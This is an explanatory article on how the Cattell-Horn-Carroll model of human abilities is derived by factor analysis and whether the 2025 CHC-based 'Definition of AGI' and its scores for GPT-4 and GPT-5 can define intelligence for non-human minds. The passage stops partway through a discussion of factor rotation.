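# Can human psychometric models such as Cattell-Horn-Carroll define intelligence for non-human minds?

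## How does the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model get its abilities from test scores?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, classifies human mental abilities on three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as knowing the meanings of words. The middle level contains about 17 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, and the top level contains a single general factor, g. Psychologists use the model to design intelligence tests and interpret the scores. In October 2025, a group of researchers also used it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broad mental capability. Critics replied that abilities found among humans may be the wrong standard for other minds.

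The abilities in the model come from factor analysis, a statistical procedure that psychologists apply to the test scores of large groups of people. The procedure analyzes how people's scores differ from one another across the tests.

### Tests that go together

A battery is a set of different tests that the same people take. For each pair of tests, a researcher can compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that plotting people's scores on one test against their scores on the other gives a rising straight line. At 0, a straight-line prediction of one score from the other is no better than guessing the average. A negative correlation means that people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. To calculate the correlation, the researcher rescales both sets of scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of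 1, then multiplies each person's two scores together and averages the products.

Charles Spearman, a former British army officer who had taken up psychology in his thirties, worked out such a table while still a graduate student. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, took boys at a preparatory school and recorded their class rank in four subjects, adjusted for age. He measured how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. For the 22 boys who were learning music, the correlations came out like this:

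| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Boys who were good at Latin and Greek tended to be good at algebra, and also at telling two nearly identical tones apart. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The sample was only twenty-two boys, and *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014) notes that all of Spearman's samples were small, but the pattern has held in larger samples for a century. *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, Kyllonen's review for the OECD, describes it as universal among cognitive tests.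 In PISA, the OECD's international survey of school pupils, the correlations between scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem solving are between 0.8 and 0.9.

### One factor behind many tests

Spearman also noticed that the correlations in the table shrink almost steadily from left to right and from top to bottom. Classics has the highest correlations with nearly every other subject, French comes next, and the order of the subjects stays much the same whichever one they are compared with. He explained this by supposing that scores on all the tests depend on one common source, to different degrees, and that anything else affecting a score is specific to that test.

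In modern terms the common source is a factor: an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations between tests and use to summarise how test-takers differ. A loading is the strength of the relation between one test and one factor. With a single factor, the whole model is one line:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The scores and the factor are both on the common scale described above. The remainder is everything specific to the test, including luck on the day. By assumption, it is uncorrelated with the factor and with the remainder of any other test.

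Multiplying two tests' equations together and averaging over people gives the correlation between the tests. Every term that contains a remainder averages to zero. The remaining term is the first loading times the second loading times the average of the squared factor. That average is 1 on this scale, so the correlation equals the product of the two loadings.

Take four tests, A to D, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their correlations must then be:

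| | B (0.7) | C (0.6) | D (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| B (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| C (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

These numbers get smaller to the right and downwards, as Spearman's do. A researcher can observe only the correlations, so has to work back from them to the loadings. Multiplying A's correlations with B and C, then dividing by the correlation between B and C, cancels the loadings of B and C and leaves A's loading squared. The square root gives A's loading, √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8. The squared loading is also the share of the variance in a test's scores (the square of the standard deviation) that is associated with the factor, which is 64% for test A and 25% for test D.

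The model can almost always fit three tests, because it has three loadings to fit three correlations. With four tests, it has only four loadings to fit six correlations, so it can fail. One way to check the fit is to calculate A's loading again from different pairs of tests. B and D give √(0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35), and C and D give √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30). Both equal 0.8 because the example was invented to fit the model. In Spearman's table, the loading of classics ranges from 0.92 to 1.02, depending on which two other subjects go into the formula, and a loading above 1 is impossible in this model. One factor fits his data closely but not exactly, and some of the scatter is bound to be chance because he tested so few boys. Modern software avoids the choice of pairs by searching for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table.

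Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". The words in brackets were a sensible precaution.

### Several factors, with g above them

Spearman's own data contained an exception to the single-factor pattern. He compared two Latin exercises (translation and grammar) with two French ones (prose and dictation). The Latin pair correlated at 0.66 and the French pair at 0.71, but Latin with French only at 0.59. If a single factor lay behind all four, the Latin exercises would share the same thing as the French ones, and the two languages would correlate perfectly once he allowed for the noise in each exercise. He got 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71), or 0.86, so the exercises in each language also shared something specific to that language. Spearman thought that this happened only when tests closely resembled one another.

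Later researchers found many such clusters. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to a larger group of college students. He used multiple-factor analysis, a method for identifying several factors at once, and sought a solution in which each test loaded heavily on only a few factors and hardly at all on the others. Thurstone reported seven "primary mental abilities". Two concerned language (understanding words and producing them quickly), and the other five were reasoning, arithmetic, picturing shapes in space, remembering which items go together, and spotting visual details fast.

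The two accounts are compatible because factors can correlate with one another. Suppose two tests each load 0.8 on fluid reasoning, two others each load 0.8 on visual processing, and the two factors correlate at 0.63. Tests from the same pair then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Tests from different pairs correlate at 0.8 × 0.63 × 0.8, or about 0.40. Every correlation is positive, so there is a positive manifold. But the one-factor model does not fit, because the formula from the last section gives the first test a loading of either 0.8 or 0.5, depending on which two other tests are used in it.

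The correlations between factors can now go through the same procedure as the correlations between tests. Fluid reasoning and visual processing correlate at 0.63. If a third factor, processing speed, correlates at 0.54 with fluid reasoning and 0.42 with visual processing, then fluid reasoning has a loading of √(0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42) = 0.9 on a more general factor above all three, called g. Visual processing has a loading of 0.7 and processing speed 0.6. A test's loading on g is its loading on its own factor multiplied by that factor's loading on g, so a reasoning test with a loading of 0.8 on fluid reasoning has a loading of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on g. Revelle credits hierarchical models of this kind with reviving Spearman's idea after Thurstone and others had argued against it.

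The CHC model's broad abilities correlate positively with one another, although critics sometimes describe them as independent. If they were independent, there would be no g to estimate. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* states that these positive correlations allow psychologists to estimate g, and that the abilities remain distinguishable. The strength of the correlations varies a good deal. Hajovsky, Niileksela and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling*, summarise an earlier analysis of 61 studies, in which reading and writing ability correlated at 0.85 with acquired knowledge, 0.45 with short-term memory and 0.25 with processing speed.

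The idea that the abilities are independent may come from the Schmid-Leiman procedure, which expresses the same result in a different form. The procedure, a version of which Carroll used, splits each test's loading on a broad ability into a loading on g and a loading on the part of that ability that g doesn't explain. In the example, the reasoning test's loading of 0.8 on fluid reasoning becomes 0.72 on g and about 0.35 on the remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated only because the procedure makes them so.

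### From Cattell to the CHC model

Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, what a person has learned from schooling and culture. People who are high on one are usually high on the other, but fluid intelligence peaks at an earlier age, which is one reason for treating them as separate abilities. Cattell's student John Horn joined him, and over the following decades Horn's list grew to eight broad abilities, with some 80 narrow ones beneath them. There were many tests to analyse, including those from the US Army Air Force, which had tried during the Second World War to write one for every mental function it could think of, from foresight and planning to mechanics and spatial orientation.

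Hundreds of studies had used different tests and methods, so John Carroll spent years reanalysing more than 460 of their datasets by a common procedure, publishing the results in 1993. According to *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, the datasets dated from between 1925 and 1987 and came mainly from Europe and the English-speaking countries, with a few from places such as Japan, Argentina and Saudi Arabia. Carroll could use factor analysis to find the factors in each dataset, but not to determine whether a "reasoning" factor in one was the same as an "induction" factor in another, because different people had taken different tests. Kyllonen notes that he decided this mostly by informed but subjective judgement about how far the content of the tests overlapped. He ended up with three levels, or strata: g at the top, eight broad abilities below it, and between 4 and 14 narrow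 abilities under each of those.

Carroll's middle level closely resembled Horn's, but they disagreed about the top level, the general factor g. Horn held that g was a statistical abstraction, not a real ability. Carroll thought it might well reflect something biological, though he conceded in print that it could turn out to be a "mathematical artifact".

McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, describes how the two theories came to share a name. Horn, Carroll and the test author Richard Woodcock met in Dallas in 1986 to discuss a revision of the Woodcock-Johnson, a commercial test battery. McGrew, who also worked on that battery, published a framework combining the two theories in 1997, and *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, dates the synthesis to the same year. In 1999 Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept "Cattell-Horn-Carroll" as an umbrella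 term, largely because one publisher was developing two test batteries with some of the same people, and the projects needed a common vocabulary. Horn and Carroll were later annoyed that readers took the label to mean they agreed with each other, and McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories, in the plural.

Critics have also objected to the commercial connection, because the Woodcock-Johnson's developers used the theory to design their tests and then used the scores to confirm the theory. McGrew accepts this criticism for the early years but considers it out of date. He cites, among other things, an analysis of more than 3,900 people and six batteries, which supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests. This is respectable evidence that the scheme sorts existing tests correctly, but weaker evidence that its list of abilities is complete, since by McGrew's own account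 the theory had become the basis for designing most of the major batteries.

### The abilities on the list

Current research on test batteries concentrates on eight broad abilities. The descriptions below follow Hajovsky and colleagues, and the sample tests come from Kyllonen.

| Broad ability | What it covers | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving new problems by logic, without relying on learned knowledge | Find the rule behind a grid of figures and apply it |
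| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Vocabulary, general information, cultural knowledge | Define words, or fill in words missing from a paragraph |
| Visual processing (Gv) | Perceiving and mentally transforming shapes | Work out how a folded sheet of paper will look when opened |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart and analysing sound patterns | Distinguish similar speech sounds |
| Short-term working memory (Gwm) | Holding information in mind while working on it | Repeat a string of digits backwards |
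| Learning efficiency (Gl) | Storing new information for minutes, hours or days | Learn a list and recall it freely |
| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Calling up stored knowledge quickly | List words that begin with S and end with N |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing easy mental tasks fast | Judge, against the clock, whether two simple words are synonyms |

The other nine of the 17 are quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, knowledge of a particular field, reaction and decision speed, psychomotor ability, psychomotor speed, and the senses of touch, smell and one's own movement. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* counts three of the 17, including touch, as unconfirmed, but reports that leading CHC researchers think the evidence may support as many as 20.

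So the number of abilities in the model is not settled. Emotional intelligence is a candidate for inclusion. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, pooled 2,322 results from 87 studies and found that abilities for reasoning about people form a group distinct from abilities for reasoning about things. But Kyllonen reports complaints that the model already has too many abilities and too little justification for some of them. The general factor often explains more of the variation in scores than the broad abilities do, and reporting a separate score for each ability can make the tests seem more precise than they are.

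The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model is the basis of most of the major intelligence tests that a psychologist gives to one person at a time, and school psychologists rely on it to work out why a child is struggling. Hajovsky and colleagues combined 49,959 correlations from 137 batteries to find out which abilities predict reading, and *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* examines how the same eight broad abilities predict mathematics. The US Department of Labor rates over 950 occupations by how much they require each of 52 abilities, and the cognitive abilities among these largely match those in the CHC model. The model has also had some influence in American death-penalty cases that depend on whether a defendant has an intellectual disability. Kyllonen expected it to be useful for evaluating machines too, but suggested that processing speed, psychomotor ability and the senses might matter less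 for them.

### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

The phrase "general intelligence" has two meanings, and arguments about AI often slide from one to the other.

In psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, "intelligence" usually means g. McGrew defines g as the factor that accounts for the largest single source of shared variance in a collection of cognitive tests, and distinguishes it from any brain mechanism that might produce it. Defined this way, g is a pattern of differences between people, so it can't be derived from one person tested once, whose score provides no correlations. A "high g" means a high position relative to other people who took the same battery.

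In everyday use, general intelligence means a capacity to handle many different kinds of problem. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) calls success in all sorts of situations the classical interpretation of the term. Since no agent has unlimited resources, the paper divides general intelligence into capability and generality. A fully general agent would succeed at every task up to some level of difficulty. The paper calls both measures "non-populational", meaning that neither depends on comparing the agent with a population of others.

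Correlations and factor loadings don't measure how much people can do. If everyone in a study scored ten points higher on every test because they could solve more problems, every correlation and loading would stay the same. In a town of identical people, each could cook, argue, navigate and do algebra as well as the others. Their scores would not vary, so factor analysis would find no g, even though each person could do many things.

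Conversely, factor analysis can extract a strong general factor from the scores of machines that can do nothing but arithmetic. If researchers tested a few hundred old pocket calculators, some with more worn-out keys than others, on addition, long division and square roots, the more worn ones would do worse on all three. The scores would therefore show a positive manifold, which would produce the general factor.

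The same caution applies to the figures for humans. According to Kyllonen, g accounts for 30 to 70% of the variance in a test score, which is variance between people. The percentage doesn't measure how much of one person's thinking on a problem would also be useful for other kinds of problem.

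## How does the 2025 definition of AGI use the model, and what is the objection?

Forecasts of when AI companies will build AGI are hard to compare because forecasters often mean different things by the term. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to settle its meaning. The paper's 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, one of the developers of the CHC model.

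*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth of skill and proficiency means depth. This definition is human-referenced, meaning that it takes human abilities or performance as its standard, but it doesn't mention the CHC model. The paper uses the model in its operationalisation, the procedure for deciding whether a concept applies, in this case whether a system is AGI. The procedure is a long list of tasks worth 100 percentage points in all. A system's total is its AGI Score, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI.

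### Ten abilities at 10% each

The tasks fall under ten abilities, each worth up to 10%. The table gives the closest CHC ability to each, and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability in the definition | Closest CHC ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge, knowledge of a particular field | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
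| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Short-term working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning efficiency | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Processing speed, reaction and decision speed | 3% | 3% |
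| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Twelve of the model's 17 or so broad abilities are on the list, some of them merged or renamed in plainer terms. Psychomotor speed is partly covered, because the speed tasks include drawing circles with a computer mouse. The definition leaves out psychomotor ability, touch, smell and the sense of one's own movement, as well as g. A psychologist estimating g would give more weight to tests with higher loadings on it, whereas the AGI Score is a plain sum.

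Other tasks have no obvious place in the CHC model. The reasoning section includes planning, theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), and a card-sorting test in which the test-taker has to infer an unstated rule from feedback. Under memory retrieval, 4 of the 10 points are for not hallucinating (making up facts). Under visual processing, 3 points are for generating images and short videos, though psychologists don't normally ask people to make videos. Under auditory processing, 3 points are for the quality of a synthetic voice.

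### How a system earns its points

"A Definition of AGI" describes the tasks and gives sample questions, but it doesn't supply a fixed test. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this more robust than a fixed set of questions, which usually covers only part of what it is meant to measure. The disadvantage, which they accept, is that two graders can arrive at different totals.

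"A Definition of AGI" takes its pass marks, where it sets them, from a variety of tests. To earn the 2% for common sense, a system must score more than 85% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and more than 80% on a set of questions about everyday morality, with internet search turned off. For science it needs the top mark in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take in high school. Roughly the top fifth of those who sit an exam often get that mark. Proficiency in one science earns 1% and in two earns the full 2%, so a system that has mastered physics and chemistry can get full marks without knowing any biology. For writing, a mark of four out of six on essay questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, earns all 3%. Graders are also supposed to check that the system hasn't memorised the answers.

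These thresholds are an uneven stand-in for a well-educated adult. "A Definition of AGI" explains that 100% represents mastery of everything it tests, which is more than a college degree implies. It would be fairly unusual for one person to get top marks in two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history, do calculus and keep a musical beat. The paper's summary table has scores for two models and no people, so it doesn't show how many well-educated adults would reach 100%.

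### From 27% to 57%

GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so it earned all of its 27% by working with text. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher, with 13 of those points coming from mathematics and reasoning and 10 from vision and hearing. Its scores are still very uneven, with full marks for reading, writing and mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. It also got no points on seven of the ten speed tasks, because it processes images and sound slowly.

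*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains why the model lost points. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition, with 32 others. The model scored zero for memory storage because its training stops before its release, so it can't keep what it learns from one session to the next. It scored zero for hallucinations because it made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific factual knowledge.

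Some of GPT-5's lost points may have a single cause. It lost reasoning points on visual puzzles, in which the test-taker must find the rule behind a set of figures. But Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher on one such test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, when given written descriptions of the puzzles. They conclude that the models probably have trouble seeing the puzzles, not reasoning about them. If so, poor vision lowers GPT-5's scores for reasoning as well as visual processing, and probably for working memory and speed too, since both include tasks with pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks draw on several abilities at once.

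All these results are more than a year old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no official AGI Score for any model released that year. In September, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against many proposed tests of general intelligence. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but the AGI Society notes that some of the other proposed abilities have not been tested directly. The FrontierMath result wouldn't raise the AGI Score, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics.

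In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, Khoja wrote that newer models had increased confidence in this forecast, but gave no new score.

### What came from factor analysis and what the authors chose

The CHC model's long research record supports some parts of the AGI Score much better than others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, separates the model's independent origin from three later choices: how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and how to certify a result.

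Factor analysis supplied most of the list of broad abilities and the evidence that they can be distinguished in people. It helps that psychologists drew up the list before the debate about GPT-5. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, a system can't pass by excelling only at a favourable selection of abilities. The paper also objects that the definition doesn't make clear whether a system qualifies if it shows the abilities only when prompted.

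Hendrycks and colleagues chose to give each ability 10% to emphasise breadth, and they concede that other weightings could be reasonable. Weights based on g loadings would be unequal. In the invented example in the previous section, fluid reasoning had a loading of 0.9 on g and processing speed only 0.6, but they count the same in the AGI Score. The weights within each ability, such as 4% for transcribing speech and 2% for deduction, are just as open to dispute.

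Even the number of abilities depends on the purpose. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same ten abilities and reduces them to two, fluid and crystallised intelligence, because two are enough for its equations.

Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to leave out touch and movement, explaining that they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or moving parts. This is a reasonable aim, but they applied it inconsistently, because sight and hearing also depend on sensors and together are worth 20% of the score.

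"A Definition of AGI" starts with humans because they are "the only existing example of general intelligence". That is a good reason to look at humans first, but a single example can't show which of its features another generally intelligent system would need. Someone who had only ever seen pigeons fly would not know whether flight required feathers.

"A Definition of AGI" lists several of its own limitations. Its conception of intelligence leaves out some faculties, such as control of the body. The knowledge tests cover only some subjects, and the sample questions are in English and assume a particular culture. In one question, the tester plays the opening of "White Christmas" and asks for the next word. The paper also warns that the total score can mislead and recommends reporting all ten scores.

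The 2025 definition doesn't present the AGI Score as a direct predictor of how much work AI will automate. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains why this caution makes sense. A score can accurately describe how a system did on certain tests, but using it to predict performance elsewhere requires separate evidence from the kind of case being predicted.

### Adding up the scores

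GPT-5's ten scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which add up to 57. Adding the scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. In *A definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage, and so would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'". On Hacker News, a technology discussion site, the user jagrsw noted that a system could be perfect on nine abilities, take practically forever to answer, and still count as 90% of an AGI, and suggested a score based on multiplication.

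The geometric mean is one such score. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A system with 5 out of 10 for everything gets 50% by either method, but uneven scores lower the geometric mean, and a single zero makes it zero. GPT-5 therefore has an AGI Score of 57% but a geometric mean of 0%. GPT-4's geometric mean is also 0%, so this measure shows no progress between the two models. A small improvement can also raise it sharply. If GPT-5 had scored 3 out of 10 for memory storage instead of 0, its AGI Score would have risen from 57% to 60%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

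Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise based on a family of averages. Each of the ten scores is first written as a fraction of full marks, *s*. Then, for a chosen number *p*:

average = (mean of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* gets smaller, low scores pull the result down further. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 to get a coherence score, which is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point higher than in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.

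Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, not zero, because the calculation replaces a score of zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. On the scores in the table above, one millionth gives a geometric mean of 15%, one thousandth gives 31%, and one billionth gives 8%, so the figure depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. The coherence score is much less sensitive to that choice, and GPT-5 still gets about 22% if zero stays zero.

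Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because there's no reason to expect percentages on different scales to agree, and a test of abstract reasoning can't show how much a missing memory should count.

The coherence score deals with the problem of averaging, but only by treating every ability on the list as essential. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would have an AGI Score of 90% and a coherence score of about 36%, whichever ability was missing. The lower score may be fair if the system can't remember anything, but deaf people would have good reason to object if the system merely can't hear.

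### The objection in numbered premises

In the Hacker News thread that pegasus started, a user called ants_everywhere wrote that it wasn't clear that the axes found by factor analysis were "necessary or sufficient to define intelligence", especially in non-humans. Reading, writing and visual processing, for example, imply that an organism has light sensors, and the commenter saw no obvious reason for every intelligent being to have them.

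The comment ends with an analogy. A definition of AGI probably shouldn't depend heavily on human data, just as a definition of music shouldn't depend entirely on one genre. Someone who had studied only string quartets might conclude that all music has harmony, and therefore decide that a drum solo wasn't music.

The argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. The abilities in the 2025 definition come from factor analysis of human test scores. (Empirical)
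2. Something could be generally intelligent without having all of these abilities. It might lack vision, for example. (Empirical)
3. Something could have all of these abilities without being generally intelligent. (Empirical)
4. A definition of general intelligence must include everything that is generally intelligent and exclude everything that isn't. (About definitions)
5. A definition meant for all kinds of mind should not depend heavily on data from only one kind. (About definitions)

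Conclusion: this list of abilities should not define general intelligence in non-human minds.

The objection can succeed even if some of its five premises are false. If a sightless being could be generally intelligent, the list would wrongly exclude it, and premise 4 rules out such an exclusion. The list would also be too inclusive if a system could have every ability on it without being generally intelligent. And if a definition for all minds shouldn't rest on human data, the list's human origin disqualifies it, even if the list happens to be correct.

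The claim that the abilities come from factor analysis is mostly true, but Hendrycks and colleagues added some of their own, such as planning and generating images. The CHC broad abilities also correlate with one another, although the commenter described the axes as seeming orthogonal, or uncorrelated.

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about which combinations of abilities are possible, so evidence from people, animals and AI systems can count for or against them. But evidence alone can't settle them, because a researcher needs some idea of what general intelligence is to decide that a sightless being has it. The commenter was also more cautious than the numbered version, and doubted that the abilities were necessary or sufficient without claiming to have shown that they weren't. The light sensors illustrate the doubt about necessity, but the commenter gave no example to illustrate the doubt about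 sufficiency, such as a system that has all the abilities but lacks general intelligence.

*a bad definition of agi*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether Hendrycks and colleagues mean that all AGIs would score 100% or only that some would. The sightless being, which would lose the ten points for visual processing and more on other tasks with pictures, would be a counterexample only to the claim that all AGIs score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues could make the weaker claim that any system with 100% is an AGI, and leave open whether others are. But they also take GPT-5's 57% as evidence of a substantial gap before AGI, which follows only if an AGI needs the abilities that GPT-5 lacks.

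"A Definition of AGI" has a better reply to premise 4. It describes its definition as being about human-level AI, which allows the reply that the definition was never meant to cover every possible kind of intelligence. Whether "general intelligence" should mean something broader depends on what the definition is for, and no test result can settle that.

The music analogy behind premise 5 is also imperfect, because listeners can compare many genres, while according to Hendrycks and colleagues there is only one existing example of general intelligence. Someone who had heard only string quartets would have to start from them to define music, but could still avoid making violins a requirement.

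## What can factors found among humans tell us about how a mind is built?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi's essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) applies principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to ten facts about different models of car, such as price, weight, horsepower and fuel economy. Two dimensions account for 83% of the variance between models. One is roughly the size of the car, and the other runs from sports cars to minivans. The two dimensions are a good summary of how cars differ, but neither is a physical part of a car. Adding the number of wheels to the data would have made no difference, because every model has four.

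The broad abilities in the CHC model also summarise differences between people. Factor analysis, which psychologists used to identify them, isn't designed to find the parts of a mind and can easily miss them. If the broad abilities were parts that every mind needs, it would matter much less that they were found by testing humans.

### Abilities that everyone has

In the imaginary town of identical people, factor analysis found no g. For the same reason, an ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no factor, however essential it is. Suppose two tests both depend on understanding the tester's instructions, and each score is a person's level of understanding plus a remainder. The remainders have a standard deviation of 3 points and are unrelated to each other and to understanding. If *s* is the standard deviation of understanding, the correlation between the tests is

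*s*² / (*s*² + 9)

The top line is the variance the two tests share, and the bottom line is the total variance of each test. The table shows what happens as people become more alike.

| Standard deviation of understanding | Correlation between the tests | Loading of each test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36/45 = 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 9/18 = 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0/9 = 0 | 0 |

If understanding averages 50 points in all four groups, it adds 50 points to the average score in the bottom row, as it does in the top row, and anyone who lost it would lose those points on both tests. But scores on the two tests are uncorrelated in the bottom row, so there is no factor.

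Real abilities can disappear from the data in this way as people grow up. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised tasks to test what children understand at different ages, such as whether they realise that pouring water into a narrower glass doesn't change the amount. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post replying to Shalizi, describes a study in which 150 children did 27 of Piaget's tasks. Every task loaded on a general factor, with loadings from 0.32 to 0.80. Nearly all healthy adults would get the water question right, so their scores on it would correlate with almost nothing, even though they understand the matter better than the children do.

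The CHC list is therefore likely to leave out abilities that almost all test-takers share. Hendrycks and colleagues filled some of these gaps, for example by adding theory of mind. The abilities on the list are there partly because people vary in them. Learning efficiency is included because some people learn faster than others. If everyone learned at the same rate, a list taken purely from factor analysis would leave it out, and GPT-5's inability to store new memories would not have lowered its score.

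### What the battery contains

People may also differ widely in an ability that a battery barely tests. Suppose a battery has two tests of pitch hearing, each loading 0.5 on g and 0.6 on a separate pitch factor uncorrelated with g, and that its other tests each load 0.8 on g. The two pitch tests correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.61, but with each other test at only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. g accounts for 0.25 of the correlation between the pitch tests, and the remaining 0.36 is the evidence for a pitch factor.

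If a researcher drops one of the pitch tests, the other still correlates at 0.40 with each of the other tests, and g fully explains those correlations. Pitch hearing still accounts for 36% of the remaining pitch test's variance, but the analysis can no longer separate it from luck on the day. Even two pitch tests are barely enough, because their correlation gives only the product of their loadings on pitch, so the researcher would want a third.

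In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave three test batteries to the same 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their relatives and spouses. In the Comprehensive Ability Battery they found a verbal factor but no spatial one, because only one of the tests was clearly spatial. In the Hawaii Battery they found a spatial factor but none for verbal knowledge. Its vocabulary test fell under a "logical reasoning" factor with Raven's matrices and a test of subtraction and multiplication. An earlier analysis of the Hawaii Battery had also found a speed factor, which depended mainly on two tests. Johnson and colleagues left out one of them, and the factor did not appear.

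Adding spatial tests to a battery can reveal a spatial factor without any change in the minds of the people tested. Carroll's 460 datasets covered far more ground than any single battery, so they were less likely to miss a factor by accident, but they could contain only tests that someone had thought to write for people.

### Different factors, same correlations

Even when the tests stay the same, their correlations don't determine what the factors are. The table gives two sets of loadings for four imaginary tests. Each set has two uncorrelated factors.

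| Test | Set 1: general | Set 1: verbal versus spatial | Set 2: verbal | Set 2: spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Spelling | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Paper folding | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Map reading | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other. For vocabulary and spelling, Set 1 gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and Set 2 gives 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.52. For vocabulary and map reading, both sets give 0.20. The other pairs match too.

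Psychologists call the step from one set to the other a rotation, because if the loadings in Set 1 are plotted as points on a graph, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives Set 2. In Set 1, every test depends on a general ability, and people also lean towards words or towards shapes. In Set 2, there are two separate abilities and no general one. Set 2 better fits Thurstone's rule that each test should load heavily on only a few factors, while someone looking for g would prefer Set 1. The two sets imply the same correlations, so testing more people would not settle which to choose.

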